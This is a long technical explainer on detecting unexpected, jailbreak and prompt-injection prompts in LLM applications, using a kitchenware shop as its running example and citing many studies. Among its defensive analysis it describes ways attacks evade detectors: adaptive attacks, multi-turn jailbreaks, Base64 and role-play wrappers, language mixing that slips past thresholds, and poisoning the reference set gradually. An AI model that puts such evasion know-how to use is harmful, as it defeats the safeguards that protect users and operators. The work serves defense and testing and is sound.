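Suppose four customers of the kitchenware shop want to replace a cracked lid. One explains this in a full paragraph, another writes "lid cracked", a third pastes in a formatted order confirmation, and the fourth writes in Polish. Their prompts can get very different out-of-distribution (OOD) scores, even though the customers all want the same thing.

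Length and spelling mainly affect scores built from token probabilities. A prompt as short as "Lid cracked" has too few tokens to move a summed likelihood ratio far from zero. Misspellings raise perplexity, but their effect largely cancels out in the ratio, as in the SMS spam.

Any detector fitted on English questions would probably flag the Polish prompt as unexpected. This is an error if the shop has Polish customers, because their questions are expected and the reference set is incomplete.

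Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, measured the effect of English dialects on filters that screen prompts for image generators. These filters look for harm, but two of them work much like the detectors above. NSFW-T is a fine-tuned DistilBERT classifier, and LatentGuard compares a prompt's embedding with the embeddings of harmful concepts. A language model rewrote 2,400 harmless prompts in five dialects. These are the false-alarm rates:

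| Version of the prompts | NSFW-T | LatentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% | 3.8% |
| African American English | 32.4% | 8.1% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 2.8% |
| Colloquial Singaporean English | 21.3% | 8.6% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 1.3% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 6.5% |

The effect of dialect on false alarms has no consistent direction, so a builder can't correct for it with a general rule. Chicano English nearly triples NSFW-T's false alarms but slightly reduces LatentGuard's, and Jamaican English does the opposite.

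Kim and colleagues also added random typos to the standard prompts until the embeddings moved as far as they do when the dialect changes. NSFW-T's false-alarm rate changed by less than half a percentage point, so that filter reacts to features of the dialects rather than to strange text in general. Kim and colleagues draw this conclusion for the filters as a group, but it doesn't fit LatentGuard's results on harmless prompts. Typos raised LatentGuard's false-alarm rate by 2.5 to 5.2 points, and for three of the five dialects, typos added more false alarms than the dialect did.

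In the embedding model that the paper used to compare texts, harmless prompts and their Chicano English versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.61, while pairs of different standard prompts from the same category averaged 0.56. A nearest-neighbour detector built on those embeddings would therefore treat a change of dialect as almost as large as a change of request.

The training data seem to be the main cause. When Kim and colleagues trained a DistilBERT classifier on standard English only, its false-alarm rates on the dialects differed from the standard rate by 11.5 points on average. When about 40 of the 4,150 training prompts (1%) were in dialect, the gap shrank to less than 0.2 points. Real customers' dialects would be harder to cover. One model wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, no native speakers checked them, and the classifier's near-perfect accuracy suggests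 the task was easy. Still, a builder can keep dialect in the reference prompts without extra work by leaving the spelling and grammar as customers wrote them.

Non-native writing also changes perplexity. Some detectors of machine-written text treat low perplexity as a sign of a machine. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that such tools misclassified more than half of a set of English essays by non-native writers. Misclassifications fell significantly when ChatGPT replaced the word choices with more native-sounding ones. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for Czech, in which essays by non-native speakers have higher entropy, and therefore higher perplexity, on average than those by native speakers.

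A prompt filter that flags only high perplexity would therefore tend to flag non-native writers less often than native writers in English, but more often in Czech. A filter that also flags unusually low perplexity, to catch repetitive gibberish, could flag non-native English writers too often unless the reference set includes their messages. The problem may be worse for short texts. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts below its 300-word minimum, and almost every message to a shop is shorter than that.

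Scores can also shift between languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) examines a reward model, which rates a language model's replies. On one safety benchmark, the reward model's median score was −22.06 in English and −13.45 in Hindi. A separate threshold at each median accepts half of the texts in that language. But when Hindi content had an English wrapper, the language identifier labelled the text English, and the lower English threshold accepted 75% of the cases. An OOD detector with one threshold per language could fail the same way when customers mix languages. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023), which describes a commercial out-of-scope detector, notes that such mixing is common in deployed chatbots but doesn't test it.

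Safety models' errors also vary by language. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports that specialised guardrail models do worse than general-purpose language models on African languages, refusing more harmless prompts and missing more harmful ones. But English isn't always the safest language. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues tested 61 language model configurations on jailbreaks in ten languages, and 22 failed most often in English. Those tests measure the models' own refusals, so they show that language matters but not how many false alarms an OOD detector would raise.

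Formatting is easier to deal with. *MELD* (2026), a detector of machine-written text, standardises look-alike characters, removes invisible characters and markup, and collapses spaces before it computes a score, so reformatted versions of a text get the same score. But a message full of invisible characters is itself unusual, and cleaning removes that signal, so a builder may want to record it first.

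A test of any of these effects has to keep the content fixed. *Style as a Confound* (2026) does this for non-native academic writing by comparing each original text with a language-edited version. The shop could shorten, misspell, reformat and translate a few hundred past questions that the detector accepted, then count how many of the altered versions it flags.

### Errors in the test labels

Some measured errors come from the test set. Larson and colleagues note that experimenters often use other datasets, or classes left out of training, as the out-of-distribution text. This doesn't guarantee that its content differs from the in-distribution text. For example, AG News labels a story about Intel's profits as science and technology, but it would also fit under business.

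Even a small overlap can distort the results. Suppose 10% of the test items labeled "unexpected" are of the expected kind and have the same distribution of scores as expected prompts. A perfect detector ranks the other 90% correctly but does no better than chance on this 10%, so its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

The effect of mislabelling on FPR95 depends on which class counts as positive. Suppose 10% of the unexpected class is mislabelled and looks like expected prompts. If expected prompts are the positive class, the threshold lets 95% of them pass, so a perfect detector also passes 95% of the mislabelled items and its miss rate is 9.5%. If the unexpected class is positive, the detector must catch 95% of it, including half of the mislabelled items. It also flags half of the expected prompts, so a perfect detector can have an FPR95 of 50%.

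With the smaller Gemma model, Shaheen and Mendelson's detector also had a good AUROC but a high FPR95 on three of the four AG News splits. Label overlap is probably not the main reason. One of the three is sport, which has little in common with the other categories, and the FPR95 was only 3% on the business split, where the misplaced earnings reports appeared. By the same arithmetic, at most about 5% of the unexpected stories on that split can be indistinguishable from business news.

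Sometimes the text alone doesn't determine the right label. The conversations in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) contain utterances that fit several intents or none. The researchers had to combine and regroup intents so that each utterance had exactly one. *GOLD* (2021) describes replies that are reasonable in general but out of scope where they appear in the dialogue.

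Translation adds further mistakes. In multilingual tests by Zhang, Patel and colleagues, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular prompts were in other languages, but severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme cases.

A builder can estimate the overlap by having people relabel a random sample of the test items without seeing the detector's scores. Rechecking only the detector's apparent errors is quicker, but it makes the detector look better than it is, because it corrects the wrong labels that count against the detector and misses those that count in its favor.

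### Harmful requests in ordinary words

Better labels would not help a detector catch harmful prompts that resemble expected ones, such as a customer asking where an ex-girlfriend's kettle was delivered. If these harmful prompts have the same score distribution as expected prompts, a detector that flags 5% of expected prompts also flags 5% of the harmful ones. Its AUROC for distinguishing the two groups is 0.5, even if it separates support questions from film reviews perfectly.

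This limits every detector that only learns what expected prompts look like. Most harmful requests are less well hidden, and T3's AUROC on collections of requests to a model ranged from 0.58 to 0.97. But the result depends on how much the requests differ from the reference set in wording or topic, not on how harmful they are.

Scores based on the typical wording of attacks also miss harmful requests that are stated plainly. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) introduces the Instruction Boundary Violation Score (IBVS), which adds points when a prompt tries to override earlier instructions, imitates a system message or asks for encoded output. A prompt that told the model to ignore its instructions and encode a secret word scored 8.4. A direct request for help taking control of a computer system and hiding the evidence scored 0.9, because it did not try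 to change the model's instructions.

A detector that scores each message separately can miss a jailbreak spread over several turns if each message is ordinary on its own. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), which deals with guardrails for encrypted prompts, describes such jailbreaks as an important weakness of current guardrails, since the intent can emerge gradually.

Detectors trained on attacks can also flag harmless prompts because of a few alarming words. In their paper on MTK, the detector that follows the ranks of neighbouring prompts through a model's layers, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injections. The guardrail model Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those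 with three. The 10.6% is only 12 prompts, but two other guardrails also flagged more prompts as the number of trigger words rose. LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model, flagged none.

The kettle prompt needs a different kind of safeguard, such as requiring the customer to prove the order is theirs before the assistant can reveal an address.

### When real prompts differ from the test data

Akinrele and Gowda tested how well detectors of prompt injections and jailbreaks carry over to new data. They trained each detector on 694 prompts from three public collections, chose its threshold on another 149, and then kept both fixed. They repeated this with three different splits of the data and averaged the results. There were four test sets:

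| Test set | Attacks | Harmless prompts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | From the training collections | From the training collections | 149 |
| Broad | Harmful requests from HarmBench | Ordinary instructions from Alpaca | 768 |
| Look-alike | A separate collection of injections | NotInject | 678 |
| Standard injection | Qualifire benchmark | Qualifire benchmark | 3,986 |

The simplest detectors counted words and word pairs. Others added a list of typical attack phrases and the IBVS features, used frozen embeddings, or fine-tuned an encoder. Hybrids combined several of these signals. The table gives accuracy at the fixed threshold:

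| Detector | Familiar | Broad | Look-alike | Standard injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 60% | 58% | 81% | 67% |
| Word counts, attack phrases and IBVS | 70% | 63% | 67% | 62% |
| Frozen embeddings | 86% | 72% | 63% | 72% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 96% | 75% | 67% | 68% |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 95% | 76% | 75% | 67% |
| RoBERTa and IBVS | 96% | 75% | 63% | 67% |

RoBERTa misclassified 4% of the familiar prompts and about a third of the prompts in the last two sets. Attacks made up 73% of the familiar prompts but half of those in the other sets. But RoBERTa's F1 averaged over the two classes, which depends less on this mix, also fell, from 0.95 to between 0.64 and 0.75.

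Word counts did best on the look-alike set, even though they were the least accurate method on familiar prompts. Adding only the list of attack phrases lowered their accuracy there from 81% to 64% because the look-alike set's harmless prompts contain such phrases by design. On familiar prompts, word counts did worse than a detector that flags everything, despite an AUROC of 0.90. Their threshold evidently transferred badly even without a change of data, which is a risk when a builder chooses a threshold using only 149 prompts.

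A new threshold would recover only part of the lost accuracy. RoBERTa's AUROC fell from 0.98 on familiar prompts to 0.84 on the standard injections. If the scores of both classes followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.84 would allow about 76% accuracy at the best threshold, whereas RoBERTa achieved 68%. By this rough estimate, most of the loss occurs because RoBERTa's scores rank the prompts less accurately.

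The results at a strict threshold confirm this. Akinrele and Gowda also reset the threshold on each test set so that each detector flagged 1% of harmless prompts. RoBERTa then caught 55% of the familiar attacks, 44% in the broad set, 11% in the look-alike set and 10% of the standard injections. They attribute much of the weakness at strict thresholds to poor calibration, where a detector's probabilities don't match the actual frequencies. But the usual correction rescales the scores without changing their order, so it wouldn't change these four figures, which are low because the detector ranks a few harmless prompts above most of the attacks.

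Small training sets add a lot of noise to such comparisons. At a 5% false-alarm rate on the look-alike set, DeBERTa caught 60% of the attacks on average, but the standard deviation across the three splits was 37 points. The detectors also struggled with short prompts that gave little context. DeBERTa had the best F1 on these prompts, yet it caught only 29% of those attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

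LLM Guard's injection scanner, a ready-made detector, was just as uneven. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it caught 33% of the standard injections, more than the other detectors in the comparison, but only 0.3% of the attacks in the look-alike set.

The choice of harmless prompts can matter as much as the choice of attacks. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports tests of a language model that judged prompts under four differently worded instructions. With one wording, it caught 93% of the injections hidden in other material and flagged 19% of harmless prompts overall, but 91% of harmless emails. This judge would be unusable in an application that handles emails, which is hard to tell from the overall rate.

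Detectors don't always do much worse on new types of attack. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, left each type of jailbreak in turn out of BERT's training and tested it on that type. It caught every example of two types and missed 4% of two others. It missed 8% of the ethical appeals, which argue that breaking the rules is morally right and are the type least like the rest.

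This test is easier than it sounds. Three of the five types are closely related, so similar prompts remained in the training data. Most of the type labels also came from classifiers that were only somewhat over 80% accurate, so some examples of the missing type probably stayed in the data under another label.

### Attackers who know the detector

The tests so far use fixed prompts. An attacker who knows the detector can adapt a prompt to evade it, which lowers the detection rate, sometimes to almost zero.

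Zhang and colleagues tested how well detectors that read a model's internal values hold up when an attacker has full access to both the model and the detector. They set the thresholds of the existing detectors to flag 5% of ordinary prompts. HiddenDetect, which looks for signs of refusal inside the model, caught almost none of the attacks adapted to evade it. On Llama-2, 81% of these attacks produced harmful output, and 78% did so without detection. On Vicuna, both figures were 90%. They calculated the share of attacks that succeeded undetected by multiplying the success rate by the evasion rate, which is exact only if success and evasion are independent.

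Zhang and colleagues report that their own detector, MTK, had a true positive rate of 0.85 on Vicuna-7B under an adaptive attack, so it missed 15% of the adapted attacks. This is far better than HiddenDetect's result, but it comes from one small model and an attack that MTK's developers designed themselves. An independent team might find a stronger attack. MTK detected 95% of ordinary attacks on Llama-2, a different model, so the ten-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker's knowledge.

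An attacker can also keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 15% chance of escaping detection, ten attempts would give an 80% chance that at least one escaped. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation is a reason to track repeated flags from the same account.

Defenders reply that attackers find it harder to satisfy several different scores at once. A change that lowers a prompt's perplexity may move its embedding further from the reference set, or make the attack less effective. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 4% of attacks escape both, but if they miss the same attacks, 20% do. An attacker who knows both detectors will look for prompts that both miss.

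Jain and colleagues' perplexity tests offer some support for the argument, because attacks adapted to look fluent also became less effective. MTK's result is consistent with it too, since Zhang and colleagues attribute HiddenDetect's failure to the layers it doesn't monitor, and MTK monitors all of them. But the two detectors also measure different things at each layer, and the ranks at different layers of one model are fairly similar.

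Tests of detectors that combine more varied signals don't include an attacker who adapts. When Akinrele and Gowda added the separate IBVS features to RoBERTa, the detection rate at 1% false alarms rose from 44% to 46% on the broad set and from 10% to 12% on the standard injections. On the look-alike set it rose from 11% to 28%, but AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.76. The two-encoder detector by Rashwan and colleagues also did well on ordinary benchmarks. These results suggest that different kinds of scores can complement each other, but they don't show how well a combination works against an attacker who knows all its parts.

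Combining detectors also requires stricter thresholds, because their false alarms add up. To guarantee a combined false alarm rate of no more than 5%, a builder with two detectors could allow each one 2.5%, but each would then catch fewer attacks than it would alone with the full 5%.

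## Setting the threshold and retraining as traffic changes

The builder needs only expected prompts to choose the threshold above which the detector flags a prompt. The builder fits the detector on part of the reference set, scores the rest, and sets the threshold at a high percentile of those held-out scores. If the kitchenware shop holds out 1,000 past questions and accepts a 2% false alarm rate, it sets the threshold so that 20 of the 1,000 score above it.

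The prompts used to set the threshold have to be held out because detectors tend to give lower scores to prompts they learned from. In a nearest-neighbour detector, for instance, each reference prompt is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of 0. A threshold based on those scores would be far too low and would flag many ordinary questions.

### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value expresses a prompt's score as a rank among *n* held-out prompts, which form the calibration set:

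*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ *S*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1)

If 9 of 999 calibration prompts score at least as high as the new prompt, *p* is 10/1,000, or 0.01. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses the opposite sign for the score, so its formula counts the calibration scores that are at least as low as the new one.

A detector that flags prompts with *p* ≤ α has a false-alarm rate of at most α. If the new prompt is expected, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it lands in the top ten 1% of the time. Tied scores can only lower that rate. This bound holds for any detector, however its scores are distributed. *p* measures how often expected prompts look at least this unusual, not the probability that the prompt is expected.

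The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. With 999 calibration prompts and α = 0.01, the actual false-alarm rate varies from one set to another with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. With 99 prompts, the standard deviation is about 1 point, and roughly one set in seven produces a rate above 2%. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, but these sometimes catch fewer outliers.

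*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav et al., 2026) recommends at least 1,000 calibration examples. It compares conformal p-values with plain thresholds for detecting phishing and spam emails, with a target of 1% false alarms. The conformal version used 2,000 legitimate emails.

| Scorer | Distinct scores | Caught, plain threshold | False alarms | Caught, conformal | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
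| Fine-tuned BERT | 1,176 | 99.6% | 0.8% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 11 | 93.8% | 4.0% | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 10 | 88.7% | 1.5% | 56.4% | 0.1% |

For BERT, the two methods barely differ. Claude's plain threshold was set using 1,705 legitimate emails, too many for chance to explain a false-alarm rate four times the target. Tied scores are the likelier cause. If 3% of legitimate emails share a score, a threshold has to flag all of them or none. A rule that flags everything at or above a percentile can flag the whole group, while the conformal rule leaves the group out when flagging it would exceed the target.

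That caution reduced GPT-4o's detections by more than a third. When Bista and colleagues averaged three varied GPT-4o runs per email, the number of distinct scores rose to 105, and the conformal version caught 73.2% with 0.5% false alarms. A builder who asks a general model for a confidence value should count the distinct values it returns before relying on a strict threshold.

### What the flags contain

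Suppose an application receives 100,000 prompts a day, of which 100 are unexpected. A detector that catches 95% of unexpected prompts, with 2% false alarms, flags 95 unexpected prompts and 1,998 expected ones. Only 95 of the 2,093 flags, or 4.5%, are right. In this table the detector always catches 95% of unexpected prompts:

| Unexpected prompts a day | False-alarm rate | Flags a day | Flags that are right |
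|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 2,093 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 195 | 49% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 6,650 | 71% |

An application that refuses every flagged prompt would turn away 21 legitimate prompts for each unexpected one it stops. Reviewing the flags by hand at a minute each would take about 35 hours a day. Rerouting is more practical, because a second check or a clarifying question delays a legitimate customer only briefly. Refusal makes more sense where unexpected prompts are common, or where answering one could do serious harm.

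Bista and colleagues suggest graded responses. Their system clears emails with *p* above 0.10, sends those between 0.01 and 0.10 to an analyst, and escalates those between 0.005 and 0.01 to a specialist. It blocks the rest, but staff can undo the block. At 100,000 prompts a day, these thresholds would flag nearly 10,000 in-distribution prompts and block about 500 of them, so a busy application needs much lower thresholds.

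Alternatively, the builder can limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the *m* p-values in a batch from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th value is at most *qk*/*m*, and flags the prompts with the *k* smallest values. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the rate at or below the chosen limit *q*, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set.

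Detecting rare unexpected prompts requires a large calibration set. To flag 95 of 100,000 prompts with *q* = 0.10, their p-values must be at most 0.000095, which is impossible with fewer than about 10,500 calibration prompts. With 999 calibration prompts, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, and the procedure would flag nothing unless about 1,000 prompts had that value. The procedure also needs a whole batch of prompts, so it suits a daily review better than immediate decisions.

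### When the calibration prompts don't match the traffic

Conformal p-values assume that the calibration prompts and new expected prompts are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probability of any particular sequence. Calibrating on questions from March breaks this assumption if customers write differently before Christmas. Updating the scoring model after calibration also breaks it. Bista and colleagues advise builders to freeze the updated model and use it to score a fresh calibration set before release.

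If the distribution of expected prompts changes by a total variation distance of ε, roughly the share of traffic that is new, the false-alarm rate is at most α + ε. Suppose the shop starts a repair service, questions about it make up 3% of expected prompts, and the detector flags all of them. With 1% false alarms on the rest, the overall rate is 3.97%.

A calibration set collected for research can be much further from real traffic. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 curated instructions, then applied them to real users' prompts from a collection called ToxicChat. They also set new thresholds on other ToxicChat prompts. These are their results for detectors running on Llama-2, with detection averaged over twelve kinds of jailbreak:

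| Detector | False alarms on real prompts, curated threshold | Attacks caught, curated threshold | Attacks caught, real-user threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear classifier on internal values | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe, which compares gradients | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

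Much of MTK's apparent accuracy therefore came from a threshold that would have caused too many false alarms on real users' prompts. The small calibration set doesn't explain the gap, because MTK raised fewer false alarms when calibrated on equally small sets of real prompts. At a stricter false-alarm target of 1%, none of the four detectors that use a model's internal values caught more than 42% of attacks on average on any of the four language models tested.

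Small changes to the threshold can also sharply change the detection rate. For one family of suffix attacks on Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942, but it detected only 11% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Builders should therefore check detection at several nearby thresholds, separately for each kind of unexpected prompt they can collect.

### Drift

Even a good calibration set goes out of date as traffic gradually changes, which is called drift. When the kitchenware shop starts selling garden furniture, "When will my garden bench arrive?" becomes a legitimate question, but the detector has learned to treat it as unexpected. New users bring new wording, and a change of interface can make messages shorter.

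*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) reports that thresholds set on early weeks of traffic raised an alarm in 12% of later normal weeks, instead of the intended 1%. Calibrating on individual accounts drawn at random didn't help, because it removed the trends and clusters in real weeks. Calibrating on whole past weeks worked better. For the shop, this suggests testing a threshold on complete weeks later than those used to set it.

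A detector's AUROC can stay high as traffic changes, even when its false alarm rate rises. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a malware detector trained on three months of files kept an AUROC of at least 0.9986 in later months, but the threshold meant to give 0.1% false alarms gave 0.35% and 0.62% in two of those months. With monthly retraining, the rate stayed between 0.03% and 0.19%, apart from one month at 0.34%. The detector classified files, not prompts, but a builder who tracks only AUROC for a prompt detector would miss the same kind of change.

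The share of prompts flagged each day is easy to track and needs no labels. A rise may mean that expected prompts have changed, that more unexpected prompts are arriving, or both, so someone has to read a sample of the flagged prompts to find out which. Reading a sample of unflagged prompts is also useful because it can reveal unexpected prompts the detector missed. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) suggests also tracking changes in the mix of topics and growth in the share of messages that fit no known topic, but leaves testing these signals to future work.

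*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system that looks for groups of unfamiliar prompts. It measures each prompt's average cosine distance to its ten nearest training examples, keeps the prompts that score above the 99th percentile of the same measure within the training data, and clusters them. Once a cluster has at least 30 members, staff decide whether it is a new kind of harm, harmless drift or noise. Staff could easily recognise a cluster of questions about garden benches as drift, even though a single such question might look like a mistake.

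### Moving the threshold, adding examples or fine-tuning again

The quickest response to drift is recalibration, which means moving the threshold without changing the detector. It works when a change in traffic shifts all the scores but leaves unexpected prompts distinguishable. For example, *SpecGuard* (2026) detects hidden triggers planted in a language model. Its average score on clean prompts ranged from 0.68 for news summaries to 0.83 for school mathematics. Prompts with a trigger averaged far below both, so the trigger was detectable in each task, but one fixed threshold would give the two tasks different false-alarm rates.

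Moving the threshold is a poor way to handle the garden furniture questions. Suppose garden questions make up 10% of expected prompts, and the detector flags 60% of them and 2% of the others, for an overall false-alarm rate of 7.8%. Raising the threshold until that rate falls to about 2% might leave 15% of garden questions and 0.6% of the others flagged. Garden customers would still have a much worse experience than other customers, and the detector would miss more unexpected prompts of every kind.

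Adding garden questions to the reference set is more precise. In a nearest-neighbour detector, an extra reference prompt cannot increase the distance from a new prompt to its *k*-th neighbour, so it creates no new false alarms at the same threshold. It mainly lowers the scores of nearby prompts. The detector may miss unexpected prompts among them, so the builder should still recalibrate.

When a detector compares expected prompts with negative examples, adding examples of one kind of prompt can also change how well it detects others. MTK uses the rank of a prompt's benign neighbours among its harmful ones. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful examples with prompts shaped like the suffix attack it had missed. With Llama-3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven kinds fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, detection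 of the suffix attack fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and average detection of the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

A builder should therefore test each change on old and new prompts before release. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) does this for a detector that compares prompts with examples of aligned and deviating behaviour. Users label the detector's alerts, false alarms become new examples of aligned prompts, and an evaluation compares the old and new sets of examples before the change takes effect. No one has tested whether users would label enough alerts for this to work.

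The shop has to fine-tune the model again when the information about expected prompts is stored in the model's parameters. The likelihood ratio, for example, changes only when the shop fine-tunes the model on garden questions, not when it adds them to a file. An encoder also needs further training if it can't distinguish a new expected topic from an unexpected one. Each update changes the scores, so the shop then has to set a new threshold.

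### Unwanted prompts in the reference set

Past traffic is a convenient source of expected prompts, but it contains unexpected ones too. Suppose 30 of the shop's 999 calibration prompts are requests for pet names, and all 30 score higher than any real support question. At α = 0.01, the detector flags a prompt only if at most nine calibration scores are at least as high. It would raise almost no false alarms but catch only about a third of new pet-name requests.

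Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured this effect on tables of numbers and on images. These are averages over six image tests with a target of 1% false alarms, where 3% of the calibration set was contaminated:

| Calibration set | Outliers caught, relative to the first row | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 1.00 | 0.5% |
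| All outliers removed | 1.55 | 1.0% |
| Highest 3% of scores removed without checking | 2.79 | 2.7% |
| Outliers removed from the 50 highest scores, after checking | 1.52 | 1.0% |
| 50 examples drawn at random, outliers removed | 0 | 0% |

Deleting the highest scores without checking them catches the most outliers, but only because it also deletes unusual normal examples, which lowers the threshold too far. Checking the 50 highest scores by hand recovers nearly all the lost detection. With a random sample of only 50 examples, the detector can't flag anything, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, which is too high to flag an outlier. The experiments didn't use text, but the method needs only scores and labels, so the shop could apply it.

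The shop could also accidentally delete legitimate prompts by recalibrating only on prompts the detector accepted. Suppose it starts with 2% false alarms and each month resets the threshold to flag 2% of the prompts that passed the previous threshold. If its traffic doesn't change, the false-alarm rate is nearly 4% after the second setting and about 22% after the twelfth. The calibration set has to include flagged prompts that a person has judged legitimate, in the same proportion as they occur in the traffic.

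If every accepted prompt enters the reference set, an attacker can also contaminate it deliberately by sending mildly unusual prompts first and more unusual ones later, so that the detector learns to accept them. Ming and colleagues still have a person confirm at the start of each update, partly because this makes such an attack harder.

### How AdaptiveGuard updates itself

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses an out-of-distribution score to decide when to update a safety filter. The filter is a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. It was trained on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts in plain language, each under 100 characters. A second loss used 17,176 jailbreaks as examples of out-of-distribution prompts, to separate their scores from those of the plain prompts.

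For each new prompt, AdaptiveGuard averages the token vectors from the second-to-last layer and computes the Mahalanobis distance from this average to the mean of the safe prompts and to the mean of the unsafe prompts. It flags the prompt if the smaller distance exceeds the 99th percentile of distances in the training set. Each flagged prompt then becomes a training example for a LoRA update.

Such an update needs a prompt labeled safe or unsafe, but Yang and colleagues don't describe how to assign the label. Every prompt they used for updates was a known attack, so the correct label was always "unsafe". In a shop, the same loop would flag the request for a hamster's name and might train the filter to treat it as unsafe, so someone has to label each flagged prompt before the update.

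The test of AdaptiveGuard used 1,050 unexpected prompts, made by applying ten jailbreak methods to unsafe requests, and 954 expected prompts in plain language (314 safe and 640 unsafe). AdaptiveGuard caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. That implies about 33 false alarms, or 3.5% of the expected prompts, although the threshold should have produced about 1%. This may well be because the threshold was set on training prompts. At the same rates, in an application with 100 unexpected prompts among 100,000, fewer than 3% of the flagged prompts would be unexpected.

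The jailbreaks were also easy to distinguish from the training prompts. Some were in code or Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and others wrapped the request in a long role-play template. The test included no harmless unexpected prompts, so it doesn't show how the detector treats ordinary requests on a new topic.

For the continual-learning test, Yang and colleagues used 992 of the jailbreaks the detector had flagged. For each type of attack, they held out 50 prompts and updated a fresh copy of the original filter on the rest, one prompt at a time. AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection of the held-out attacks after 2 to 38 updates, with a median of 2. Llama Guard, updated in the same way, needed 4 to 44, with a median of 4. But the detector had flagged the held-out attacks too, so the test doesn't measure learning from attacks the detector misses.

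Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on harmful prompts in ordinary wording. The detector flagged none of the examples for two kinds of misinformation, so the filter never updated. For four other threats, it flagged 20% to 60% of the examples. Ming's team has a competing system, but one would expect this result from a detector that measures unfamiliar form.

### Forgetting

A model that learns from new prompts can lose accuracy on old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Yang and colleagues measured this on the 954 plain prompts. AdaptiveGuard had a median F1 of 85% after the updates, and the score moved by no more than 0.4 points while the model was being updated. When they updated all the parameters instead of using LoRA, F1 fell to 80%.

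That 80% may be worse than it looks, because a filter that calls all 954 prompts unsafe has an F1 of 80.3% if "unsafe" is the positive class. The updates contained only unsafe examples, so full fine-tuning could have taught the filter to block nearly everything, which would also give it a perfect score on a held-out set of attacks. The false-alarm rate on safe prompts would show whether it did, but Yang and colleagues don't report it.

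They also updated one filter on all ten attack types in turn, without resetting it between rounds. It caught every held-out attack when they used all the update prompts, and 98% when they stopped each round early. They conclude that the filter still catches earlier attack types, but after each round they tested it only on the type it had just been updated on. To check this, they would need to retest the first type after the tenth round.

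Ming and colleagues guard against both problems in their system, which the security company Sangfor uses in its product. For each update, they train a new model from the base on all the examples kept so far, including harmless prompts that resemble the new threat as well as harmful ones. They deploy the new version only if its F1 is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. F1 on one kind of misinformation rose from 21.6% to 99.0% with the update that added it, and was still 99.1% four versions later. An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work.

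## Computing cost, and how much accuracy it buys over simple scores

Most of a detector's computation comes from passing the prompt through a language model. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so a pass takes roughly 2 operations per parameter per token. For a 200-token prompt, a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 2 × 7 billion × 200 = 2.8 trillion operations.

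| Detector | Models that read the prompt | Operations for 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | Two with 7 billion parameters | 5.6 trillion |
| T3 | Three embedding models with at most 0.6 billion each | At most 0.72 trillion |
| Distance between embeddings | One embedding model with 0.6 billion | 0.24 trillion |
| Distance between embeddings | RoBERTa-base, with 0.125 billion | 0.05 trillion |

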